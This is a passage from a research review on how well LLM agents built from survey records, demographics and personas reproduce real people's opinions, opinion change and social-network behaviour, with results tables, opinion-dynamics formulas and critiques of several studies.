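2. They read three comments from a Reddit forum where people debate each other's views. The set was mostly for, mostly against or fairly neutral.
3. They rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

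At the end, they answered demographic questions and a short Big Five questionnaire. Each of six models then simulated every participant. The agent received the person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and trait scores, together with the same three comments, and had to give the person's final stance:

| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | Mean absolute error |
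|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only the Llama agents had a statistically significant tendency to end up too low or too high. This is encouraging for the other five, but it is a weak test of whether they simulate individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest error. Its typical agent missed the person's final stance by most of a step on the scale.

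Errors in one condition can also offset errors in another. Gemini agents that saw the statement in favour of universal basic income lowered their support by 0.54 points on average, while those that saw the statement against it lowered theirs by only 0.05. People lowered their support by similar amounts, 0.43 after the statement in favour and 0.36 after the one against. Much of the agents' accuracy also comes from the starting stance itself. Many participants did not change their minds, so a program that repeated their first answer would have been exactly right about them.

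Pohl and colleagues found three differences between people and agents that held for all six models. Agents gave neutral answers too often and extreme ones too rarely, with small exceptions. They also changed their stance more often than people but usually by less, whereas people tended either to keep their stance or to change it by more. The agents' rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they simulated. Participants disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, while agents running on the same model mostly preferred the same ones, whatever their persona.

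The researchers then removed the demographics, the trait scores or both from the persona for three of the models. This had no consistent effect. For GPT-5-Mini, the average difference was 0.011 with the complete persona and −0.005 with both removed. But an average difference would not show whether individual agents matched their source people more closely.

The human participants provide better evidence. Their demographics and traits hardly predicted how their opinions changed, so a model had little to gain from using this information. Even so, agreeableness predicted how far Claude and Qwen agents changed their stance, and ethnicity and education predicted this for GPT-5.2 agents, although none of these had a noticeable effect in people. In this respect, the agents behaved like stereotypes of agreeable or educated people.

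When the models had to guess the starting stances from the rest of the persona, their guesses again included too few strong opinions, and all six distributions differed significantly from the human one. After the models updated these guesses, the average final stance was too high or too low for all six. Five of them had passed this test earlier, so their success had depended on people's real answers.

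Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, using 12 open models to simulate 341 people. Each agent received a person's demographics and Big Five traits, rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, then saw other people's ratings and could change its own. The highest correlation between the agents' and people's first ratings was 0.31. Even that correlation may partly reflect differences between statements rather than between people. After seeing other people's ratings, 11 of the 12 models moved towards them more consistently than the participants did.

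### Simulation drift

A simulation with several rounds uses the stances from one round as the starting stances for the next. Even if every agent begins with its source person's real opinion, small errors in the first round make the starting opinions in the second slightly wrong. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They expect it to get worse as the agents move further from the real starting stances, because the updates were realistic only when agents started from those. Many researchers assign starting stances at random, and these would be wrong from the first round.

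Pohl and colleagues simulated only one round, so drift is a prediction from their results. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, provide evidence over many rounds. They had groups of 30 agents post about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using three open model families. They measured the opinion in each post and fitted an extended version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model:

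$$x(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}} W x(t) + \lambda_0\, x(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

The first two terms capture the influence of current opinions and of the agent's own initial opinion. The new term pulls the agent towards an opinion $b$ that all agents of a model share on a topic. The three weights add up to 1.

The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding the agents of it. The weight on the shared opinion was between 0.17 and 0.37, and including it reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. With the values for Llama 3.1 on gun control, the starting opinions would hardly matter, since a group that all started at −1 would settle at about 0.63 and one that all started at 1 would settle at about 0.87. Probine and colleagues warn that the shared opinion may partly come from the prompts or from how they measured opinions.

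Other agents stay closer to their initial opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) describes discussions between five agents whose prompts let them take their initial beliefs into account. Most of the LLMs roughly followed the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, DeepSeek V3 most closely and Mistral Large least. Reminding agents of their initial beliefs can't alone explain the difference from the larger groups, because the agents in those groups were reminded too. A good fit to the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model also doesn't rule out a pull towards the LLM's own view.

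A more drastic remedy is to keep the opinion outside the language model. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent's belief is a number $b$ that changes after every message:

$$b' = b + \eta\,(e - b) + \rho\,(b_0 - b)$$

The message moves the belief towards the evidence $e$ it contains, and the last term pulls the belief back towards its starting value $b_0$. Conversation still introduces errors, because models distort beliefs when they put them into words or read them from text. The GPT models exaggerated both sides, Llama 4 Scout shifted everything downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified negative views. A stronger pull towards $b_0$ reduced the effect of these errors. The researcher can therefore control drift, but still needs Marta's real opinion for $b_0$ and has to decide how stubborn she is.

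### Guessing one belief from another

If nobody has asked Marta about the wind farm, her answers on related matters may be more useful than her age or occupation. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) introduced choosing such answers with a belief network, a map of which beliefs tend to go together in real people. The data came from 564 Americans who had rated 64 controversial statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

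A statistical method called factor analysis looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together across people. It produced nine clusters. One contained beliefs about the supernatural, such as ghosts and astrology, and another contained partisan questions about gun control, global warming and unions. From each cluster, the researchers took the statement most typical of it and gave the agent its source person's opinion on that statement. They then compared the agent's ratings of the other statements in the cluster with the person's. The table gives the mean absolute error:

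| What the agent received | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Demographics and one belief from another cluster | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| One belief from the same cluster | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| Demographics and one belief from the same cluster | 1.34 | 1.16 |

A single related belief reduced the error more than all the demographics did, while an unrelated one made almost no difference. To check that the agents weren't just repeating the rating in the prompt, Chuang and colleagues stated the belief twice, once in reverse so that "true" became "false". Most of the improvement remained.

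The benefit depended heavily on the subject. Adding the related belief to the demographics cut ChatGPT's error on supernatural statements from 2.58 to 1.26, but on partisan ones only from 1.41 to 1.34. With GPT-4o mini, the partisan error fell from 1.19 to 1.15. The demographics hardly reduced the error on partisan statements either, so the small gain can't be explained by their having already revealed people's politics. Knowing Marta's view on gun laws might therefore help little in predicting her view on wind power.

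Part of the large gain may also have nothing to do with individuals. ChatGPT's initial answers about the supernatural were far from most people's. Giving it one person's rating of such a statement could move its answers closer to the typical level for the whole cluster, which would reduce the error even if it couldn't tell two people apart. Comparing this gain with the gain from somebody else's rating of the same statement would separate the two effects.

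Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) had already used related answers without a belief network. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, they gave a version of GPT-3 a person's earlier survey answers on the same broad topic. The model predicted 47% of the remaining answers correctly from demographics and ideology alone, 51% when up to 16 earlier answers were added, and 54% when only the eight closest in meaning to the question were added. With three similar answers, it predicted 53% correctly. A researcher who can ask only a few questions should therefore choose ones close to the event.

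*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* ran a stricter test, using a survey from after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open models received a person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the distribution of answers in the population, and predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model got 52.1% right, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a conventional program trained on other respondents' answers, reached 58.3%, and a statistical model using only demographics reached 47.0%.

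The paper describes the language model's result as roughly 90% of the random forest's. But always choosing the most common answer already achieves 80% of the random forest's result, so with the 28 answers, the language model improved on that baseline by about half as much as the random forest did.

The models did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged 23.3%, while the random forest reached 56.1%, so the other answers contained enough information to do better. The paper suggests that safety training makes the models hedge on this sensitive subject. If so, a model may be a poor source of starting stances on the events people argue about most.

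Related beliefs don't always have an advantage. On Debate.org, earlier stances were on average barely more useful than demographics that included ideology. All these tests also used questions that researchers selected in advance, often with several related answers available. For a new event, the person's record may contain nothing as closely related.

### Events newer than the data

Suppose the county announces a large battery site next to the planned turbines, a week after a fire at a similar site elsewhere. Marta has never mentioned batteries, and no poll has covered them. Her record ends before the event, and the model's training data may too.

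If the training data covers the event but Marta's record doesn't, the model may have learned how the public reacted, and even how the dispute ended, but not how she reacted. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) cites studies in which role-playing models revealed things from after their character's time. An agent meant to be hearing about the fire for the first time could likewise draw on the later investigation in its answer. Because of such leaks, a simulation can look accurate on a past event and then fail on a new one.

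When an event is newer than the model's training data, the model has to extrapolate from older disputes. *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with a large American survey from 2022. Across ideological groups, the simulated answers on banning abortion correlated 0.98 with the real ones. But the model could not extrapolate to American involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began after its training data ended.

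Adding news to the prompt gives an agent the facts of an event, but not a particular person's reaction to them. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined models' daily predictions, made during the 2024 US presidential campaign, of the share of voters with a favourable opinion of each candidate. All nine model versions overestimated Kamala Harris's share, and the typical prediction was 10 to 15 points above the polls. Versions with internet search were not consistently better, even though they could have looked up current polls. These predictions involved no personas, and today's models may search more effectively, but the result shows that access to news doesn't remove a model's existing lean.

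Researchers can also train a model on the news. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to online news, television or radio and asked them about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The answers helped predict the opinions of people who used those media, especially people who followed them closely. A model trained on the county newspaper might estimate how its readers will react to the battery site. But Marta and Dale may both read that newspaper, so their agents would still need personal information to form different opinions.

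None of these methods replaces asking people once the event has happened. A researcher who can reach only some of them can use the Friedkin-Johnsen model to decide whom to ask. If Dale never changes his mind and Marta is half stubborn, the final average is three quarters of his starting opinion plus one quarter of hers, so a researcher with time for only one phone call should call Dale. The researcher can then run the simulation with several starting opinions for Marta to see whether the outcome depends on them.

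## Does a fuller survey record make the copy more faithful?

In the experiment with belief networks, one related opinion reduced a model's error more than all of a person's demographics did. A record of several hundred answers should contain many related opinions, so an agent given that record should rely less on group membership. A fuller record helped considerably in some studies, but in the largest one it hardly brought the agents' answers closer to those of the real people.

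### Turning 500 answers into a prompt

Most of this work uses or imitates one public data set, Twin-2K-500. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe how they recruited a sample of Americans that was representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and paid them to take four online surveys. The 2,058 people who finished all four spent almost two and a half hours on them. The first three surveys contained 500 questions:

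| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | Party, religion, income |
| Personality | 279 | The Big Five, empathy, anxiety, thrift |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Sharing money with a stranger, accepting a risk |
| Experiments on biases in judgement | 48 | Guessing a number after seeing a high or low one |
| Purchases | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a given price |

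The fourth survey repeated the 88 questions in the last two rows, which provides a measure of test-retest consistency.

A program then writes out every question the participant saw, along with the answer options and the participant's answer. Marta's record, for instance, would include the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative", the scale from 1 to 5 and her answer of 2. A complete record is about 128,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The new question comes after the record, and the model has to answer it as this person would.

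In their own test, Toubia and colleagues left the 88 repeated questions out of the prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini predict the answers. Its accuracy was 71.7%, and people's own consistency was 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 88%, but random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised. The agents therefore covered a little over half of the distance from random answers to people's own consistency. In the reanalysis by Ahn and colleagues, predicting the average answer to each question did better than these agents.

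Some of the errors were large. Almost 99% of the agents correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, compared with about 10% of the people. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the agents did.

### Nineteen new studies

Many of those 88 questions came from famous experiments, which the model had probably read about in training. For a harder test, Peng and colleagues invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The subjects included misinformation, hiring algorithms, online privacy and luxury goods. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions for each participant, this time with the person's whole record in the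 prompt:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| *No model: random answers* | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation in the second row is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version too.)

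The full record did not make the agents significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but it did make them better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. The correlation between the agents' answers and people's own was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the agents almost always captured something about individuals. But the average correlation, 0.197, is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

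The agents' average answers were not very accurate either, typically differing from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. By the team's rough calculation, surveying about ten real people would estimate that mean similarly well.

The agents did relatively well on outcomes involving cognitive skills, personality or people's dealings with technology. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others, which is a problem for anyone simulating a local political dispute.

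### Better at ranking people, but hardly closer to them

The clearest example of correlation rising much more than accuracy is Lack of Control, an outcome for which people rated how little control they felt they had. The correlation between agents and people was 0.105 with demographics only and 0.555 with the full record, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. On a seven-point scale, this would mean that the typical error shrank from about 0.65 points to 0.56.

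Agents can rank people correctly without coming much closer to their actual answers, as in the earlier example where every guess was 15 points too high. The record probably helped so much here because it includes 43 questions about anxiety and depression, which are closely related to feeling a loss of control.

A little algebra shows why the same thing happens on average across the 164 outcomes. Suppose that the agents' average answer to a question is correct. Let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of people's answers, $\sigma_t$ that of the agents' answers, and $r$ the correlation between the two. The mean squared error is then

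$$\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2r\,\sigma_h\sigma_t$$

If all agents gave the average answer, $\sigma_t$ would be 0 and the error would be $\sigma_h^2$. Differences between the agents therefore reduce the error only if

$$\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_h} < 2r$$

With a correlation of 0.197, the agents' spread would have to be less than about 39% of people's. Ahn and colleagues found a median of 63% in the data from these studies. So the agents differ from one another more than is good for their accuracy, considering how poorly those differences match the real ones. (The accuracy in the table uses absolute errors, so the threshold is only a guide.)

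The agents' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues count as a failure. Only a higher correlation would improve both the guesses about individuals and the simulated population.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and describe five. The distances below are average differences between two sets of answers, as a share of the scale:

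1. Insufficient individuation. The agents' answers were 0.175 away from those of a generic agent but 0.252 away from those of their own source people.
2. Stereotyping. They were only 0.132 away from the answers of agents that had just the person's demographics.
3. Representation bias. The agents were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
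4. Ideological bias. They trusted other people more than their source people did and were more willing to pay taxes for health care. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
5. Hyper-rationality. They tended to know the correct answer to factual questions and to avoid common errors of judgement.

The distances for individuation and stereotyping make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because people don't repeat their own answers exactly. When participants repeated the 88 questions in the fourth survey, their answers shifted by an average of about 0.18 of the scale. If they are equally inconsistent on the new questions, even an excellent copy might be no closer to its source person than these agents were to the generic one.

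Agents given only demographics were 0.254 away from people's answers, and agents given the full record were almost as far away, at 0.252. The extra answers in the prompt changed the agents' responses by 0.132 on average, though some of this was random variation between runs. For many outcomes, the model must have moved away from the stereotype in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

Hyper-rationality may partly explain the higher accuracy for educated people, since an agent that gets every fact right will resemble people who know many facts. If so, giving the model more information about a less educated person won't improve accuracy unless it also leads the model to make that person's mistakes.

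In a new experiment, people tended to stay with the preselected option, but the agents did not. In a classic version of the same experiment, however, the agents strongly preferred the preselected option. They had presumably learned the published result, which has nothing to do with the individual records in their prompts.

To test whether the records contained enough information, the team trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction program that combines many small decision trees, on other participants' full records and their real answers for each outcome. Even with 650 people in the training data, the average correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. So for this program, too, the 500 answers were of limited use in predicting how people would respond in the new studies.

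By this standard the agents did quite well at ranking people. XGBoost needed real answers from about 180 participants to match the agents' correlation and from about 75 to match their accuracy, while the agents needed none. The ridge regressions by Ahn and colleagues suggest that the model missed some usable information in the records, but even a model that used the records perfectly might have fallen well short of a faithful copy.

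### Larger gains from other surveys

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much higher correlations with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They took 949 questions from 2023 and set 183 aside at random for testing. The agents for 500 participants always received 38 demographic facts, plus up to 728 other answers. This table shows two of the three open models in their most successful setup, with raw answers in the prompt and reasoning before each reply:

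| Answers added to the demographics | Qwen 3: accuracy (%) | Qwen 3: correlation | Gemma 4: accuracy (%) | Gemma 4: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 0.299 | 74.8 | 0.362 |
| 182 | 70.7 | 0.359 | 70.5 | 0.337 |
| 364 | 73.5 | 0.468 | 75.5 | 0.454 |
| 546 | 75.3 | 0.565 | 77.2 | 0.542 |
| 728 | 76.7 | 0.590 | 78.8 | 0.502 |

The first 182 answers made both models less accurate, and the last 182 lowered Gemma's correlation, but both measures rose steadily in between. The agents' answers were also spread about as widely as people's, with an average ratio across all setups of 0.99 for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. By the inequality above, agents' answers with a correlation of 0.59 can vary as much as people's without being less accurate than the average answer.

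In a simpler setup with Qwen 3, the full record also helped most where a faithful copy needs it, on questions the model often got wrong without information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the test questions into thirds by the model's accuracy without that information. The full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third but by only 2.2 points on the easiest, where the model's default answer was usually already right for most people.

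However, many of the test questions were about facts. Only 7 of the 183 were in the category of attitudes, values and personality, while 41 were about migration and integration and 30 about housing and household equipment. A model that reads that Marta owns her house can infer that she pays no rent, which is a correct use of her data but requires no insight into how she thinks. The panel also includes many refugees and recent migrants, whose different circumstances make them easier to tell apart. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest instead that each answer in the German panel carries more information about the individual than one in Twin-2K-500. This may also be true, since personality questions make up more than half of the American record.

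Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested more subjective questions with a survey of Europeans over 50. They built agents for people in France, Germany and Spain using a small version of Qwen 3. Some agents had seven demographic facts, while others also had the rest of the person's answers, about 175 in all. The 15 test questions covered subjects such as retirement, health and satisfaction with life. With demographics alone, 42% of the agents' answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with 28% with the fuller record.

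The agents' answers also matched individual people more closely, which a better distribution doesn't show by itself. The correlation between agents and people rose from 0.08 to 0.28 for the chance of still working full-time after 63, and from 0.31 to 0.49 for life satisfaction. A random forest trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 and 0.61, so the records contained more information than the agents used.

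The fuller record also brought the agents' ability closer to people's. When asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest, nearly all the demographic agents gave the correct answer, €2,420. The agents with the fuller record made more mistakes, including the common one of forgetting that interest earns interest, but still far fewer than people did.

In a further test, Garzón and colleagues built agents from about 465 answers per person in an American survey and asked them about saving for retirement. They measured how similar the answers were among agents of the same age group and gender, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than those of other agents. On saving habits, demographic agents scored 0.17 and agents with the fuller record scored 0.06. The lower score suggests less stereotyping by age and gender, but the survey respondents had not answered these questions themselves,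 so the correct value is unknown.

The researchers also compared the agents with an earlier study of 270 Americans, in which the effect of one attitude on saving sometimes depended on another. Only agents with the fuller record showed statistically significant effects of this kind, and the abstract presents this as a success. But some of this added variety did not match the human data. The interaction between risk tolerance and thinking about the future had the wrong sign (−0.09, compared with 0.13 in people), and another effect was absent in people.

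### Raw answers, summaries and retrieval

Processing a long record takes a lot of computing, so researchers have tried to shorten it. In the 19 studies, a summary of about 13,000 characters, which replaced the answers to each questionnaire with a score and a percentile, worked almost as well as the full 128,000. A summary also came close in Toubia and colleagues' work, scoring 70.1% compared with 71.7% for the full record.

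The choice between raw answers and a written summary mattered more with the German data. Raw answers beat a summary by 6.2 points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but by only 0.8 for Qwen 3, where the difference may be due to chance. In one example from Kinzinger and Hartmann, a participant chose the lowest of six options for a statement about being annoyed when others take attention away from her, but the summary recorded only that she does not react with annoyance. That wording doesn't show whether she rejected the statement completely or only mildly. A summary that keeps the numbers, like the one by Peng and colleagues, avoids this problem.

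If only part of the record fits into the prompt, the researcher has to choose which answers to include. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions by normalised entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers are divided among $k$ options:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$. If half the county says yes to a question and half says no, the entropy is 1. If 99% say yes, it is about 0.08, and Marta's answer will probably do little to distinguish her from her neighbours. Questions picked at random worked just as well as high-entropy ones. Entropy measures how much people disagree on a question, not whether their answers are relevant to the one the agent has to predict. People may be evenly divided between cats and dogs, but knowing which Marta prefers is unlikely to help the agent predict her opinion of wind farms.

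Retrieval tries to select for relevance. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested it on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They built agents from answers given before 2023 and tested them on later ones, always from a different type of questionnaire. In one task, for example, answers to one-off surveys had to predict answers to the panel's regular surveys on subjects such as health, politics and family. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on that task:

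| What the model received | Exact matches (%) | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8 | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7 | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1 | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar wording | 52.9 | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with similar meaning | 53.1 | 0.306 |

(The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical.)

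Each addition helped a little, improving the distribution more than the individual predictions. Searching by wording worked about as well as searching by meaning. Jia and colleagues did not put the whole raw record into a prompt, so we can't tell whether retrieval works better than including everything.

The agents were most accurate on questions where people mostly agreed and for people with common patterns of answers, and least accurate for people with unusual patterns. A program that always chose the most common answer would show the same pattern of accuracy. When the researchers grouped people with similar answers into clusters and did the same with their agents, the two sets of clusters agreed hardly better than chance in nearly every version. Someone who used the agents to find distinct types of voters or customers would therefore have found the wrong types.

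The choice of model made little difference. With the best setup for each, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each matched 51% to 54% of the Dutch answers. Changing the model did not help Peng and colleagues either, even when they tried Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Their best results came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232.

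Having the model reason before answering had mixed effects. In the German study, it raised the average correlation by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4 but barely changed accuracy, and it made the models 3 to 21 times slower. For the agents of Toubia and colleagues, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 70.4%.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that compare a fuller record with demographics differ most clearly in where they got their test questions:

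| Study | Test questions | Change from demographics to the fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | New studies, months later | Accuracy 74.6% → 74.8%, correlation 0.145 → 0.197 |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | Another type of questionnaire, later | Exact matches 50.7% → 53.1% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann (Qwen 3) | Other questions from the same survey | Accuracy 71.7% → 76.7%, correlation 0.299 → 0.590 |
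| Garzón and colleagues | One question at a time from the same survey | Correlation 0.08 → 0.28 (work after 63), 0.31 → 0.49 (life satisfaction) |

The gains were larger when the test questions came from the same survey as the record. We would expect this if agents mainly benefit from answers closely related to the question. Garzón and colleagues removed only the test question from the prompt and point out that related questions may have improved the results. For example, an agent predicting how someone rates their health could read that person's answer about how often they feel full of energy. The Lack of Control result fits the same explanation. Four studies are too few to rule out other explanations, because the surveys also differ in country, subject and participants.

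Better models are unlikely to explain the larger gains, since those came from small open models that researchers can run on their own computers. But a model needs some ability to use a persona. Demographics improved the average scores in the studies with larger models, whereas Taday Morocho and colleagues found no clear benefit from them using a version of Llama 2 from 2023 and a very small version of Qwen 3. They warn that a model given several attributes at once may answer in line with one while distorting the effect of another. They tested only demographics, so their results don't show whether a fuller record would have helped.

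The choice of baseline also makes some gains look larger. Compared with using no persona, the full record improved accuracy by up to 10.8 points in one setup of Kinzinger and Hartmann's German study and by 1.4 points in the American studies by Peng and colleagues. About half of the German gain came from demographics. Whether a fuller record improves on a stereotype depends on how much the remaining answers add. They added 5.6 points in the German study and 0.2 points in the American studies.

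Researchers also test for stereotyping in different ways. Garzón and colleagues mostly looked for agents that were too similar to one another, and found that a fuller record reduced the similarity. Peng and colleagues found that agents were closer to a demographic persona than to the person. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. If Marta's agent stops answering like a typical rural Republican and starts answering like a randomly chosen American, the population becomes more varied, but the agent may be no closer to Marta.

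Park and colleagues found that agents given both interviews and surveys were slightly closer to the person than to the group, which seems to contradict the results of Peng and colleagues. Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions, not across people. Their accuracy of 0.86 on the General Social Survey is normalised, so it can't be compared with 0.748. The comparable figure from the first test of Twin-2K-500 is about the same, at 0.88, although the two teams scored answers differently.

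The rest of the conflict may again come from how similar the record was to the test, since the two-hour interviews overlapped with the General Social Survey. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders can't check how much they overlapped, because the interview data are not public.

A direct test would keep the same people and questions but remove the most closely related answers from the record in steps. A researcher might first give Marta's agent her opinions on turbines elsewhere, electricity prices and the power company, then only those on prices and the company, and finally none of her answers about energy. If the agent's answer about the wind farm changed from yes to no along the way, the hundreds of remaining answers would not have been enough to keep it from reverting to the stereotype. Garzón and colleagues did not try this because somebody would have to judge which questions are related,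 but a researcher could avoid that judgment by removing the answers that best predict other people's answers to the test question.

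## What happens to the starting personas when agents interact?

Researchers have also gradually removed parts of the personas of agents interacting on a simulated social network. Removing true statements about people made the simulation more realistic by some measures.

An agent on such a network rereads its persona before every decision. Suppose Marta sees as many posts by Democrats as by Republicans. She is half as likely to repost a Democrat's post as a Republican's and, after reposting, half as likely to follow the author, so she follows one Democrat for every four Republicans. If her agent exaggerates both preferences and is only a quarter as likely at each step, it follows one Democrat for every sixteen Republicans. Its next feed will contain fewer Democrats, because the feed draws partly on the accounts it follows, and these mostly repost their own side. In opinion simulations, such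 errors carry over from round to round as simulation drift, but here they also affect whose posts the agent sees.

The E-I index (external minus internal) measures how divided the resulting network is:

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

$EL$ is the number of ties between members of different parties and $IL$ the number within the same party. Marta has one tie to the other party for every four within her own, so her index is (1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6. Her agent has one for every sixteen, which gives about −0.88. At −1, nobody follows anyone from the other party. The index also depends on the sizes of the groups. In a county where 80% of people are Republicans and the rest Democrats, following people at random would give about −0.36.

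### A platform that stays divided

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social media platform with 500 agents based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. A language model added occupations and detailed hobbies to the personas. The agents could share news, repost and follow one another. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and half from popular posts by others. Only about 8% of ties crossed party lines (an average E-I index of −0.84 over five runs). The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than others (a correlation of 0.11).

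They then tried six changes to the platform, in more extreme forms than a real company would adopt. Showing the newest posts instead of the most popular ones spread attention more evenly but didn't make the network less divided. Showing more posts from the other party had little effect. Favouring posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning improved cross-party ties the most, but it moved the index only to −0.74. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that the problem may lie in the basic architecture of social media, where emotional reposting determines who gains followers. They presented this as a starting point for further research, not a definitive finding.

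However, every version of the platform used the same kind of persona. If the personas made agents reject nearly everyone from the other party, no change to the feed could have helped much, and the results would look the same as if the platform's architecture were the cause.

### Taking out love, hate, party and vote

Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, tested this by keeping the platform fixed and changing the personas. They based the personas on respondents to the 2020 election survey, who rated parties, politicians and groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. As in earlier simulations, a program turned ratings of 10 or below into "You hate" statements and ratings of 90 or above into "You love" statements. If Marta gave the Democrats 8, the Republicans 72 and scientists 91, the program would write that her agent hates Democrats and loves scientists, but omit her moderate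 warmth towards her own party. It would also write "hate" for a rating of 0, just as for her 8, but nothing for an 11.

Each agent had an internal persona and a public biography. The persona was part of the prompt for every decision the agent made, and no other agent could see it. The biography was a model's summary of the persona in at most 140 characters. Other agents saw the biography when deciding whether to follow the author of something they had reposted.

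The researchers first removed the love and hate statements, then the party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and then the vote ("You voted for Joe Biden in 2020"). Even the shortest persona included demographics, interests, the problems the person considered most important and an ideology such as "slightly liberal". The researchers first edited only the biographies, then the internal personas as well. They ran each version ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps.

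Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire about the two parties. The thermometer gap is an agent's rating of its own party minus its rating of the other one:

| Internal persona | Thermometer gap | Views of party members' character | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points larger than in the survey | Own party good, other party bad, almost without exception | Almost none |
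| Without love and hate | About the same as in the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Republicans close to the 21.5% found among real politicians, Democrats not yet |
| Also without vote | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Democrats close to it too |

With the full persona, every Democratic and Republican agent described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. The love and hate statements came from thermometer ratings and mainly affected those ratings. Party membership affected how agents judged people and whom they followed.

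In an earlier version of the experiment in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), editing only the public biographies had small effects that were not statistically significant. Hiding the biographies altogether had also hardly affected the divisions on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. This is probably because an agent reads a biography only after its internal persona has guided its choice of a post to repost.

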